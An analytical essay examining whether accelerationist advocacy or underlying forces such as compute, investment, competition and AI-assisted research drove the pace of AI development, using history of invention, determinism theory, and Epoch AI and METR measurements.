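# Accelerationism and the pace of AI development: separating advocacy from technological momentum

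## What would it mean for accelerationism to speed up AI?

Accelerationism, applied to artificial intelligence, is the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible, and also the organised advocacy of that view. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022. AI systems have improved quickly since then, and investors and political advisers who share much of the movement's outlook have gained influence in Washington. Critics often hold the advocates responsible for the pace of AI development. Others reply that computing power, investment and competition between companies would have advanced AI just as far without them. This dispute is about what caused the progress, so people can take either side whether they welcome fast AI development or dread it.

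### From Nick Land to the White House

The word "accelerationism" began as a criticism. According to e-flux's *Escape Velocities*, the theorist Benjamin Noys coined it for certain French thinkers of the 1970s, including Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who sought liberation in capitalism's disruptive energy. The English philosopher Nick Land later became the central figure. In CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026), a hostile opinion writer summarizes Land's position as the belief that capitalism intensifies by its own dynamics, that superintelligent AI is inherent in those dynamics, and that nobody can stop it. Land wrote in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) that people would probably be too slow to think the matter through before it overtook them.

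E/acc added a call to action. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022 in a post that he later admitted was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It argues from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up, including life, intelligence and capitalism. The *Notes* considers capitalism a form of intelligence because competition moves resources towards the organisations most useful to civilisation. It argues that this selection needs variety, which central control suppresses, and that heavy regulation therefore slows progress. It concludes that people should help the process along rather than merely acknowledge it, whereas Land thinks the process needs no help.

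The movement made few specific practical demands, which will make its effects harder to find. Its founders wanted freedom to experiment and little regulation. In *The Automation Race*, a New York Times report of December 2023, Roose adds that the movement preferred publishing AI software openly to leaving it with large corporations. The founders also said they supported work on making AI reliable, as long as it was not driven by fear.

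In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he had been a quantum computing engineer at Google and then co-founded Extropic, an AI chip start-up that had raised about $14 million in early funding. By then the movement was also gathering in person. Roose describes hundreds of people at a San Francisco nightclub under a banner that read "Accelerate or Die". The movement's well-placed sympathisers included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and some of them put "e/acc" in their online profiles.

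Andreessen did the most to spread the idea beyond that circle. He published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023 and the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October. The Manifesto names Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and covers much more than AI. Jones (2023), reporting its publication, highlighted a forecast that the human population could reach 50 billion and go on to settle other planets. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, treated it as a political text from the start. The Manifesto defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and likens preventing life-saving AI to murder.

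The political wing is usually called the "tech right". Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, compares it with e/acc and describes the tech right as more nationalist, wanting speed so that the United States stays ahead of China. Its figures include David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, along with Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The last three founded a super PAC, a fund that may spend without limit on elections, to support candidates who favour AI. *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, from the Spanish technology site Xataka, traces a single line from Land through e/acc and Andreessen's firm to Sacks in the White House. The line is plausible as a history of ideas, but it doesn't show that each link caused the next, since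 an investor with large holdings in technology has reasons to dislike regulation that are unrelated to Land's ideas.

### Movement, coalition and companies

Arguments about accelerationism tend to merge three groups of people, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from that.

"Accelerationism" can mean the self-declared movement of Verdon, his co-founders, and others who use the label. The movement has posts, parties and manifestos, and mainly influences what people believe and choose to work on. The word can also mean the coalition that lobbies for light regulation. Many of the coalition's members never call themselves e/acc, and some would find the movement's thermodynamic arguments absurd. The coalition has money and access to officials, and it influences laws.

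The companies that build the most capable models compete for revenue and position, and they can do so under leaders whose beliefs are nearly opposite to accelerationism. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in the early days of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that e/acc set out to mock and that counts the dangers of AI among its priorities. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that he now distances himself from the movement. Anthropic is nonetheless at the frontier, for reasons other than a belief that caution amounts to murder.

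Some people both advocate and build. Brockman helps to run a leading laboratory and helped to found the super PAC, and Verdon promotes accelerationist ideas and sells hardware, so it works better to classify acts than people. Brockman's political spending is advocacy, while OpenAI's training runs count as an effect of advocacy only to the extent that they would have been smaller or later without it.

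Claims about statutes, and about federal rules that override state ones, are about the lobbying coalition. Claims that manifestos and bold forecasts attract talent and capital are about the movement and the investors and executives who use its language. Claims about a backlash can be about either group. Spending on chips and rivalry between laboratories are the companies' own activities, and they count as effects of accelerationism only if someone can show that advocacy changed them.

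### Months, not points

Pace here means the rate at which the best AI systems become more capable. Deployment is how quickly people and firms put existing systems to use. Public debate conflates the two, and Texas Public Radio describes both e/acc and the tech right as wanting faster development and faster deployment. But a rule that keeps chatbots away from children slows deployment and may not slow capability gains, while a cap on the size of training runs would slow capability gains and might leave deployment largely unchanged. The two still affect each other, because income from deployed products funds later training. Anyone who argues from one to the other has to explain that link.

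A common measure of frontier AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compiled by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. It combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, so that old and new models can be compared on one scale even after the newer ones have mastered the older tests. Epoch AI cautions that a single ECI score means nothing by itself, but the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

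How much a gap in ECI scores means is debatable. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, a forum essay, objects that the size of those intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as the model's capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. In November 2026, *AI #196*, a newsletter issue, reported that OpenAI had proposed a different measure for pacing, the perplexity of its models during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

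The way round the problem is to measure the effect in time. Take some level of capability, c. Let T₁(c) be the date on which a model first reached it, and T₀(c) the date on which a model would first have reached it without the advocacy. The effect of the advocacy at that level is then

Δ(c) = T₀(c) − T₁(c).

If a model crossed the level in March 2025 and would have crossed it in June without the advocacy, Δ is three months. Δ is zero if the advocacy made no difference and negative if it held AI back. Rescaling the capability measure doesn't change these dates as long as the models stay in the same order, but a measure that ranks them differently can give a different answer.

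The question is how many months earlier the world reached a given capability than it would have without the advocacy. The actual date, T₁, is on record. Nobody can observe T₀, the date in the counterfactual where the advocacy was absent. The underlying momentum is the progress that would still have happened in that counterfactual.

The counterfactual removes the advocacy and its effects, and leaves everything else in place. It keeps an investor who would have funded a data centre anyway, but not one who did so because the Manifesto persuaded them. Others would have filled some of the gap, since some investors would still have spoken out against regulation if Andreessen had written nothing. The answer also depends on which group is removed. A world without e/acc would lack some posts, parties and essays, while a world without any lobby for light regulation might have different laws. Showing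 that e/acc made no difference would therefore not settle whether the lobby did.

### Who gives which answer

Critics of accelerationism usually hold that advocacy drives the pace. The most direct version of this view is *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026), in which Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls accelerationism a juggernaut and the "chief article of faith" among leaders of the AI industry and the Trump administration. To support a claim about pace, he would have to show that those leaders would have acted differently without that faith, and he doesn't try to. His evidence is a set of quotations and the point that the loudest advocates have money in AI. TheS second point partly undermines his case, since people with money in AI have a motive for speed with or without a philosophy. Most of the harms he lists, such as lost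 jobs, disinformation and damage to children's mental health, also come from deployment. Hyams sits on the board of a super PAC that campaigns for limits on AI, so he is also an advocate.

The academic version of the claim is milder. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that developing advanced AI inside an economy that pursues endless growth will increase its dangers. They write that accelerationist ideology is currently influencing AI development and describe what accelerationists believe, but they don't trace what those beliefs changed. Elsewhere, they name competition, profit and speed as the incentives behind AI. Their figures show the computation used to train frontier models doubling every five to six months from 2010 to 2024. That trend began twelve years before e/acc appeared. Accelerationism could still have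 had some influence, but it would probably appear as a departure from the trend, and O'Neill and colleagues don't look for one.

Other critics make weaker claims about accelerationism's influence than they seem to. The CounterPunch writer calls AI development a coercive political project, but says that a "state-capitalist oligopoly" drives it and that ideology supports it, which makes ideology secondary. Okolo (2025), in *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, writes that the idea has gained traction in Silicon Valley, which is a claim about its popularity rather than its effect on the pace of AI development.

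The opposing view is that other forces set the pace of AI development and advocacy reflects it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) puts this most boldly, arguing that physical constraints and economic incentives lead humanity to roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. It at least offers evidence about causes. Inventors working independently have often made the same invention at nearly the same time, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

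A six-month speed-up would still fit within the two-year gap. It would not contradict the thesis of Barnett and colleagues, which is about which technologies arrive and in what order. They acknowledge that barriers can delay a technology and that people can choose to hasten it. If a barrier can delay AI by six months, then advocates who prevent the barrier have brought AI forward by six months. Barnett and colleagues are also hardly neutral. Fortune reported that all three came from Epoch AI and now work at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. In a reply, the Cosmos Institute accuses them of using inevitability to excuse the choice to accelerate.

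The GPT-4 example helps date any effect the movement had on AI progress. If OpenAI trained the model in the year of the first e/acc posts, and well before the Manifesto, the movement can have had little to do with progress up to that point. Any sizeable effect would have to be on later progress.

A third group of writers suspects that the advocacy has mixed or perverse effects. In October 2023 the columnist Ezra Klein, quoted in Fortune (2023), called this style of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice", arguing that contempt for the public turns people against growth. The musician Grimes, who moved in the same circles and played at the nightclub party, had warned e/acc's founders that March that they were frightening people, and that frightened people at non-profits would press for regulation. Both were predictions offered without a test. 404 Media's *Big Tech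 Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* presents the backfire as something that has already happened ("decel" is the movement's insult for anyone who wants to slow down). Texas Public Radio, however, found Trump and his advisers overwhelmingly in favour of speed in September 2026, so the two outlets disagree about whether the policy favours acceleration.

On this view, Δ has a positive part, from the barriers advocates prevented and the people they recruited, and a negative part, from the opposition they provoked. A total near zero could mean that the advocacy had no effect, or that it had large effects in both directions that roughly cancelled out.

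## Does technology advance without advocates?

The claim that AI would have progressed just as quickly without accelerationists rests on an older idea that inventions arrive when the necessary conditions exist, regardless of who is around to make them. The main evidence for that idea is a pattern Barnett and colleagues cite, in which people working separately make the same invention at about the same time.

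### Bell, Gray and the replaceable inventor

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Near-simultaneous inventions like this are common, according to the technology writer Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Potter's other examples include Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, who both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle, who independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

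In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that many discoveries made by one person would also have been made by others if they hadn't dropped their work on seeing the result in print.

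The cases do show that individuals are replaceable. If Bell had died in 1875, the world would still have had a telephone, probably with very little delay. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) makes a much stronger claim based on the cases, that a replay of history would produce the same inventions in a very similar order. But in *Progression of the Inevitable* he admits that convincing proof would require running history more than once. The same essay cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. They worked over several decades, so the count is weak evidence of when a good bulb was due.

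Inventions can also come long after they become possible. Potter takes the example of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser, from the historian Joan Bromberg. Its scientific and technical ingredients had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to (Roughly) Daily. Urgent need doesn't guarantee speed either. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

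A deeper problem with using these cases to judge advocacy is that inventors who never met could still have had the same customers, funders and reading. Kilby and Noyce both worked for American electronics companies at a time when the armed forces wanted smaller circuits. Without that demand, both inventions might have come later. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when knowledge and tools accumulate and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem, sometimes because of a social need. Advocates try to change that attention, along with funding and law. Removing a successful advocate from history would therefore change the conditions shared by every inventor, which removing Bell would not do.

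*How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes research on a natural experiment, the First World War, which largely cut scientists on the two sides off from each other. The share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent, and the topics the two groups studied drifted further apart each year. This suggests that much of their earlier convergence had depended on reading one another's work.

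### How long would the wait have been?

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out the inventions that only one person made, so they can't show how common simultaneous invention is. Clancy looks for studies that can. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy estimates from this that the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a common database before publication, more than one team independently worked out 2.9 per cent of the proteins. For American patents the figure is around 0.02 per cent.

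Clancy turns these figures into a rough estimate of how long the world would wait if a discoverer gave up. Let p be the chance that somebody else makes the discovery in a given year, and assume that it stays the same. The chance that nobody has made it after n years is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 to 3 per cent, the chance that nobody has made the discovery after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent. Merton's abandoned projects mean that p could be higher than the surveys suggest, and it may change as knowledge grows.

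Ideas that people expect to be important have many more people looking for them. The most popular group of related proteins, for example, drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If such an idea has a 10 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that it goes unfound for twenty years falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that the central ideas of science and technology would probably be found even without their original discoverers, but that more minor or specialised ideas might not be.

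Many people plainly expect AI to be important, so this is good evidence that losing any one researcher or company would not have prevented it. It is much weaker evidence that the delay would have been only months. Even if p, the chance of a replacement appearing in a given year, is 10 per cent, the wait is more likely than not to exceed six years. For an even chance of a replacement within six months, p would have to be 75 per cent. Several well-funded companies pursuing similar methods may well reach that figure, but that depends on the particular companies.

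### Determinism and momentum

Technological determinism is the family of theories that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a careful version in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that technologies appear in a fairly fixed order because each one needs earlier knowledge and a workforce and industry able to build it. Nobody could have built a nuclear power station in 1700, however much they wanted one. His evidence included simultaneous invention and the lack of great leaps ahead of existing knowledge.

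People who cite Heilbroner's theory often leave out that he thought determinism held mainly in one historical period, when markets had unleashed technical change and the institutions that might guide it were still weak. On his view, technology's apparent independence depends partly on politics, and a lobby that keeps those institutions weak would help to maintain it.

In his theory of technological momentum, Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that society has a good deal of influence over a young technological system, but that as the system grows it acquires expensive equipment, trained staff, suppliers and customers that make it harder to redirect. One of his examples was the German chemical company BASF, which had built up plant and expertise to make ammonia at high pressure. After the First World War it looked for other uses for them, moving on to methanol and then synthetic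 petrol. Its existing plant and expertise gave the company a reason to pursue synthetic petrol, whether or not anyone believed in it as a cause.

Hughes's theory suggests that advocates matter most when a system is young. E/acc arrived in 2022, when large companies had already committed data centres and research staff to AI but governments had written few rules for it. The movement was therefore late to influence the technical system, though it could still influence the law. Hughes's concept of momentum also includes the people an established industry pays to defend it, so it is broader than underlying momentum, which excludes advocacy.

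Constructivists reply that determinists explain a technology's success in hindsight. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this case in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. Young men admired the high-wheeled model as a test of nerve, while other riders thought it dangerous. The low "safety" bicycle became the standard design only after these groups had settled what a bicycle was for. Dotson (2015) extends the constructivist approach to the belief in inevitability itself, examining Silicon Valley's talk of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors shouldn't need permission to try something.

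The constructivists are better at explaining the form a technology takes than how soon a useful version appears. The causes they propose are also hard to verify. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to American buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine. But batteries also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which would have hurt electric cars whatever buyers' tastes were.

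### Why competition might do the advocates' work

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile constructivists and determinists in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that constructivists can be right about particular choices in particular places while determinists are right about the broad path of technology over long periods. He called his proposed mechanism for the broad path military–economic adaptationism.

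States and companies differ in which technologies they use and how they organise themselves around them. Some combinations of technology and organisation make a group richer or stronger in war. A group without them may lose territory, customers or its independence, or its leaders may see the danger and copy the rival. The advantageous combinations spread through both defeat and imitation. This can happen even if nobody likes the result, because a state that would rather live without a weapon has to consider what happens if its neighbour builds one.

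The idea has a forerunner in Marxist theory. Bertram argues in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* that more advanced technology makes a society more likely to survive conflict and competition. It is sensible to claim only a higher likelihood, since many advanced societies have lost wars.

The mechanism is strong when rivals can ruin one another, when a technology gives a large advantage soon enough to matter, and when rivals can see and copy that advantage. It is weak when a group is protected from competitors, when the payoff is distant or doubtful, or when an agreement binds all the rivals. For example, Maas's essay lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who kept the country largely closed to foreigners. After American warships forced the country open in the 1850s, its rulers rearmed quickly.

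Most of these conditions favour the mechanism in AI. A company with a better model can win customers within weeks, and rivals copy successful methods. If one company's leaders lost their enthusiasm for speed, a rival could take that company's place. Advocacy inside any single company may therefore change little.

A company loses its competitive position when it falls behind its rivals. If a rule slows every competitor equally, none of them loses its position by obeying, even if they all advance more slowly than the technology allows. A lobby that blocks such a rule can make development faster than it would have been, even in a fiercely competitive industry, because competition would not have made up for the slowdown. The effect would be smaller if foreign developers were not bound by the rule and were close enough behind to overtake.

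Dafoe's mechanism also works best over long periods, in which weaker arrangements have time to fail. It gives good reason to expect that some state or company would eventually build a highly advantageous technology, but it can't be used to predict the month. The political theorist Samuel Bagg gives a related warning about Darwinian explanations of society. He thinks culture may well evolve in a Darwinian way, but denies that social scientists must therefore make major changes to how they work. Researchers still have to find out who adopted a technology and why.

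### The inventions nobody remembers

The historical record is biased towards determinism because it tends to preserve more about technologies that people built than about those they considered and dropped. Maas argues in Verfassungsblog that this leads historians and forecasters to underestimate how often people have held back. Suppose that 100 valuable technologies were feasible in some period, people built 60, and records survive for only 10 of the other 40. A historian would find that 60 out of 70 were built, or 86 per cent, when the true figure was 60 per cent.

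When a state gives up on a promising weapon because of its risks or a treaty, later observers may wrongly assume that the weapon would never have worked, and that the state would have raced to build it if it had. Anyone who reasons this way can dismiss every counterexample to technological inevitability by calling the abandoned technology unviable.

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, though Maas says many still need checking. A smaller collection, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes geoengineering and nuclear power in some countries. Grace concludes from similar examples that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think. She also objects to treating any pressure above zero as if it were unlimited.

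That objection is sound, but the collections are also biased, because their compilers were looking for cases of restraint. Some of the projects were too expensive or didn't work. Maas attributes the end of nuclear-powered aircraft to both cost and risk, and a determinist can easily accept that a project was dropped because it cost too much. He also doubts that the history transfers neatly to AI. Past projects were easier to stop when they had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them, and he considers these features absent or weaker in AI. The objection is a good reason to distrust the claim that powerful technologies always get built, but it doesn't show how strong the pressure to build is in any one case.

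Delays are even harder to see in the historical record than abandoned projects. The record shows when the maser was invented, but few people ask whether it could have been invented twenty years earlier.

### If it's inevitable, why campaign?

Accelerationists have their own difficulty with inevitability. If technology and capital advance by their own logic, a movement to push them along seems pointless.

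Land mostly avoids the problem, because he predicts more than he recruits. Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes the closing lines of his essay, where he says that people will inevitably decide they have to do something about the process, and that the versions of accelerationism that win out tend to laugh at them. But elsewhere he accepts that politics affects the speed of the process. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes an early book in which Land writes that political intervention has always restrained the harsher possibilities of competition. He later described a "decelerator" that grows alongside industrial capitalism and drains its momentum, and he blamed the left for it.

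The founders of e/acc are more open to the objection that technology needs no advocates if it advances on its own, because they do recruit. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes a sentence from the *Notes* in which they define e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as aiming to make its end point arrive sooner. Yet they don't expect the process to continue without help. According to The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists worry that fears about technology have become so entrenched that they could end its progress. Verdon told listeners that many engineers at large companies had come to hate themselves for their work, and that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were heroes.

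Accelerationists can defend themselves better with their own physics than with their talk of faith. Thermodynamics determines which way a reaction tends to go, but not how fast. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but it turns into graphite too slowly to notice. A catalyst can speed up a reaction without changing where it ends. Accelerationists can likewise say that advanced AI is coming in any case, and that their advocacy is meant to bring it sooner by removing laws, fears and shortages of money or talent.

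Such obstacles can delay a technology even when they are mostly imagined. Maas mentions that English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Someone who corrected this mistake could have brought the machines into use much earlier without inventing anything.

A second defence is that campaigning is part of the process by which technology advances. Marxists gave a similar answer when critics asked why they organised for a revolution they considered inevitable. They said it would come because people organised for it. On this view, advocacy in general is necessary, although any particular advocate may be as replaceable as Bell.

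Both defences are coherent, but accelerationists who use them can no longer tell opponents that resistance is futile, which is one of their favourite arguments. If campaigners can bring a technology forward by removing obstacles, their opponents can delay it by adding some. Critics who blame accelerationists for the pace of AI must likewise accept that the pace was open to influence, including their own.

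## What has driven the pace of AI?

Accelerationists are only one group that might influence the pace of AI. Companies have trained each generation of models with more computing power, better methods and more money than the last, and recently with help from the models themselves. Advocacy could affect the pace only by adding to these inputs or acting through them. We therefore first need to establish which inputs were already growing in May 2022, when e/acc's first post appeared.

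### Compute, efficiency and money

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was growing long before e/acc. O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling time equivalent to growth of four to five times a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) measures it by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That requirement fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Efficiency was therefore also improving before e/acc, though one figure for seven years can't show whether the rate changed. Efficiency gains also depend on compute, because researchers need to train models to test their ideas.

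Gains in compute and efficiency multiply each other. A company that has four times as much compute and uses it 2.5 times as efficiently can train models as if it had ten times as much compute. Researchers call this product "effective compute".

Investment was also growing before 2022. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Over the next three years the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft roughly doubled, although Amazon spent much of its share on warehouses, and by 2025 the total had more than doubled again. Even so, demand for chips has at times exceeded supply. Compute prices have historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they had risen by 30 per cent in four months.

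Most of the revenue came later. OpenAI had sold access to its models since 2020, but the mass market began when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth accelerated partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold, became a larger share of the total.

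Revenue is the input whose timing best fits an effect of e/acc. But OpenAI built ChatGPT on a line of models it had begun years before the movement existed, and customers had an obvious reason to pay for it.

### The turn in 2024

The frontier did speed up after e/acc appeared. Epoch AI estimates that scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Anyone who wants to credit the advocates can point out that Andreessen had published his Manifesto six months earlier. These are the main dates:

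| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | First e/acc post |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | Andreessen publishes the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| April 2024 | Epoch AI's estimated turning point in ECI growth |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning model |

The Manifesto appeared only six months before the turn, too late to explain much of it. A developer that released a model in the spring of 2024 had usually settled its design and secured the chips well before then. ChatGPT came out 17 months before the turn, which gave rivals time to raise money, buy chips and train competing models. E/acc began 23 months before, early enough to have had an effect too, but the dates can't show whether the movement caused much of the speed-up or none of it.

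The evidence for a change in method is better. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up since 2023 in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of one in three: the time horizon, the ECI, and an index of mathematics tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time.

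Across those three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves fit the individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact rate.

This explanation could still hold even though the first reasoning model came five months after the estimated turn in April. If scores jump suddenly and someone fits a bent line without a gap, the line has to start climbing before the jump to meet the later points. The true change could therefore have come some months after April.

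Epoch AI's findings fit a new training method better than they fit more money, more talent or looser rules. Any of those three should have helped both kinds of model, while a new method should have helped mainly the models that used it. Advocacy might still have helped to pay for the new method, but in May 2023, before the Manifesto appeared, OpenAI had already published research on rewarding the correct steps in a model's mathematical reasoning.

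Some of this gain may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of compute spending. While that fraction is small, a company can multiply its reinforcement learning compute many times without buying many more chips. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute.

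### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on what is driving AI progress now comes from one company, Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They examined scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing, code and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 employees.

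METR tracked progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

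METR's factor of 1.9 and Epoch AI's 90 per cent are equivalent, but they measure different speed-ups. Epoch AI's estimate covers the best models from any developer and a speed-up that began in 2024. METR's covers one developer and a second speed-up that began about eighteen months later.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but press reports give different ranges for the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR as saying that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives 1.1 to 2.9, the range of estimates METR gets by analysing the benchmarks in different ways. The low end of that range would mean hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval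 is narrower than either range because it applies to one analysis of one index.

Lorica also reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. That figure is closer to the pace of AI as a whole, which depends on the best systems anywhere. The gap may be partly because Anthropic was catching up. Todd had noted months earlier that Anthropic used to lag on the ECI, and METR warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But METR had this kind of access only at Anthropic, so the 1.4 could miss progress that other companies have made but not yet released. Unreleased models made a difference at Anthropic, whose own published estimate had been 1.7 without the newest of them.

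METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although compute kept growing and contributing to progress as before. Todd had considered an unusually large increase in compute one of the likelier explanations for the leap Anthropic made with Mythos, a model from early 2026. METR's finding counts against that as an explanation for the whole year's acceleration.

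METR tentatively guesses that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

The guess puts a rough limit on the contribution of all other causes. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, the extra progress is 0.9 of the old rate. AI contributes 0.72 of the old rate, leaving 0.18 for new methods, better hiring, more funding and any effect of accelerationist advocacy. This remainder is only a rough estimate, because it relies on a guess and assumes that the causes simply add up.

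Accelerationist belief is an unlikely cause at Anthropic. On 12 September, during the assessment, its chief executive, Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said this information was confidential and could speed up other developers. According to thezvi, the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, they also cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full text.

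Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercial secrets and avoiding a "roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

METR is a fairly credible source. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it free use of their models. Even so, METR says that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about the results. The 1.9 figure comes from an index that METR describes publicly, but outsiders have to take the 80 per cent figure almost entirely on trust.

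The assessment also suggests that outsiders learn late about changes in pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration.

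### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI's own help with research is the only input that clearly accelerated after 2022. Anthropic reports that the amount of code each of its engineers merged into its software was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude, the company's AI model, started running code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The start of the increase coincided with a change in what the models could do, three years after e/acc's first post.

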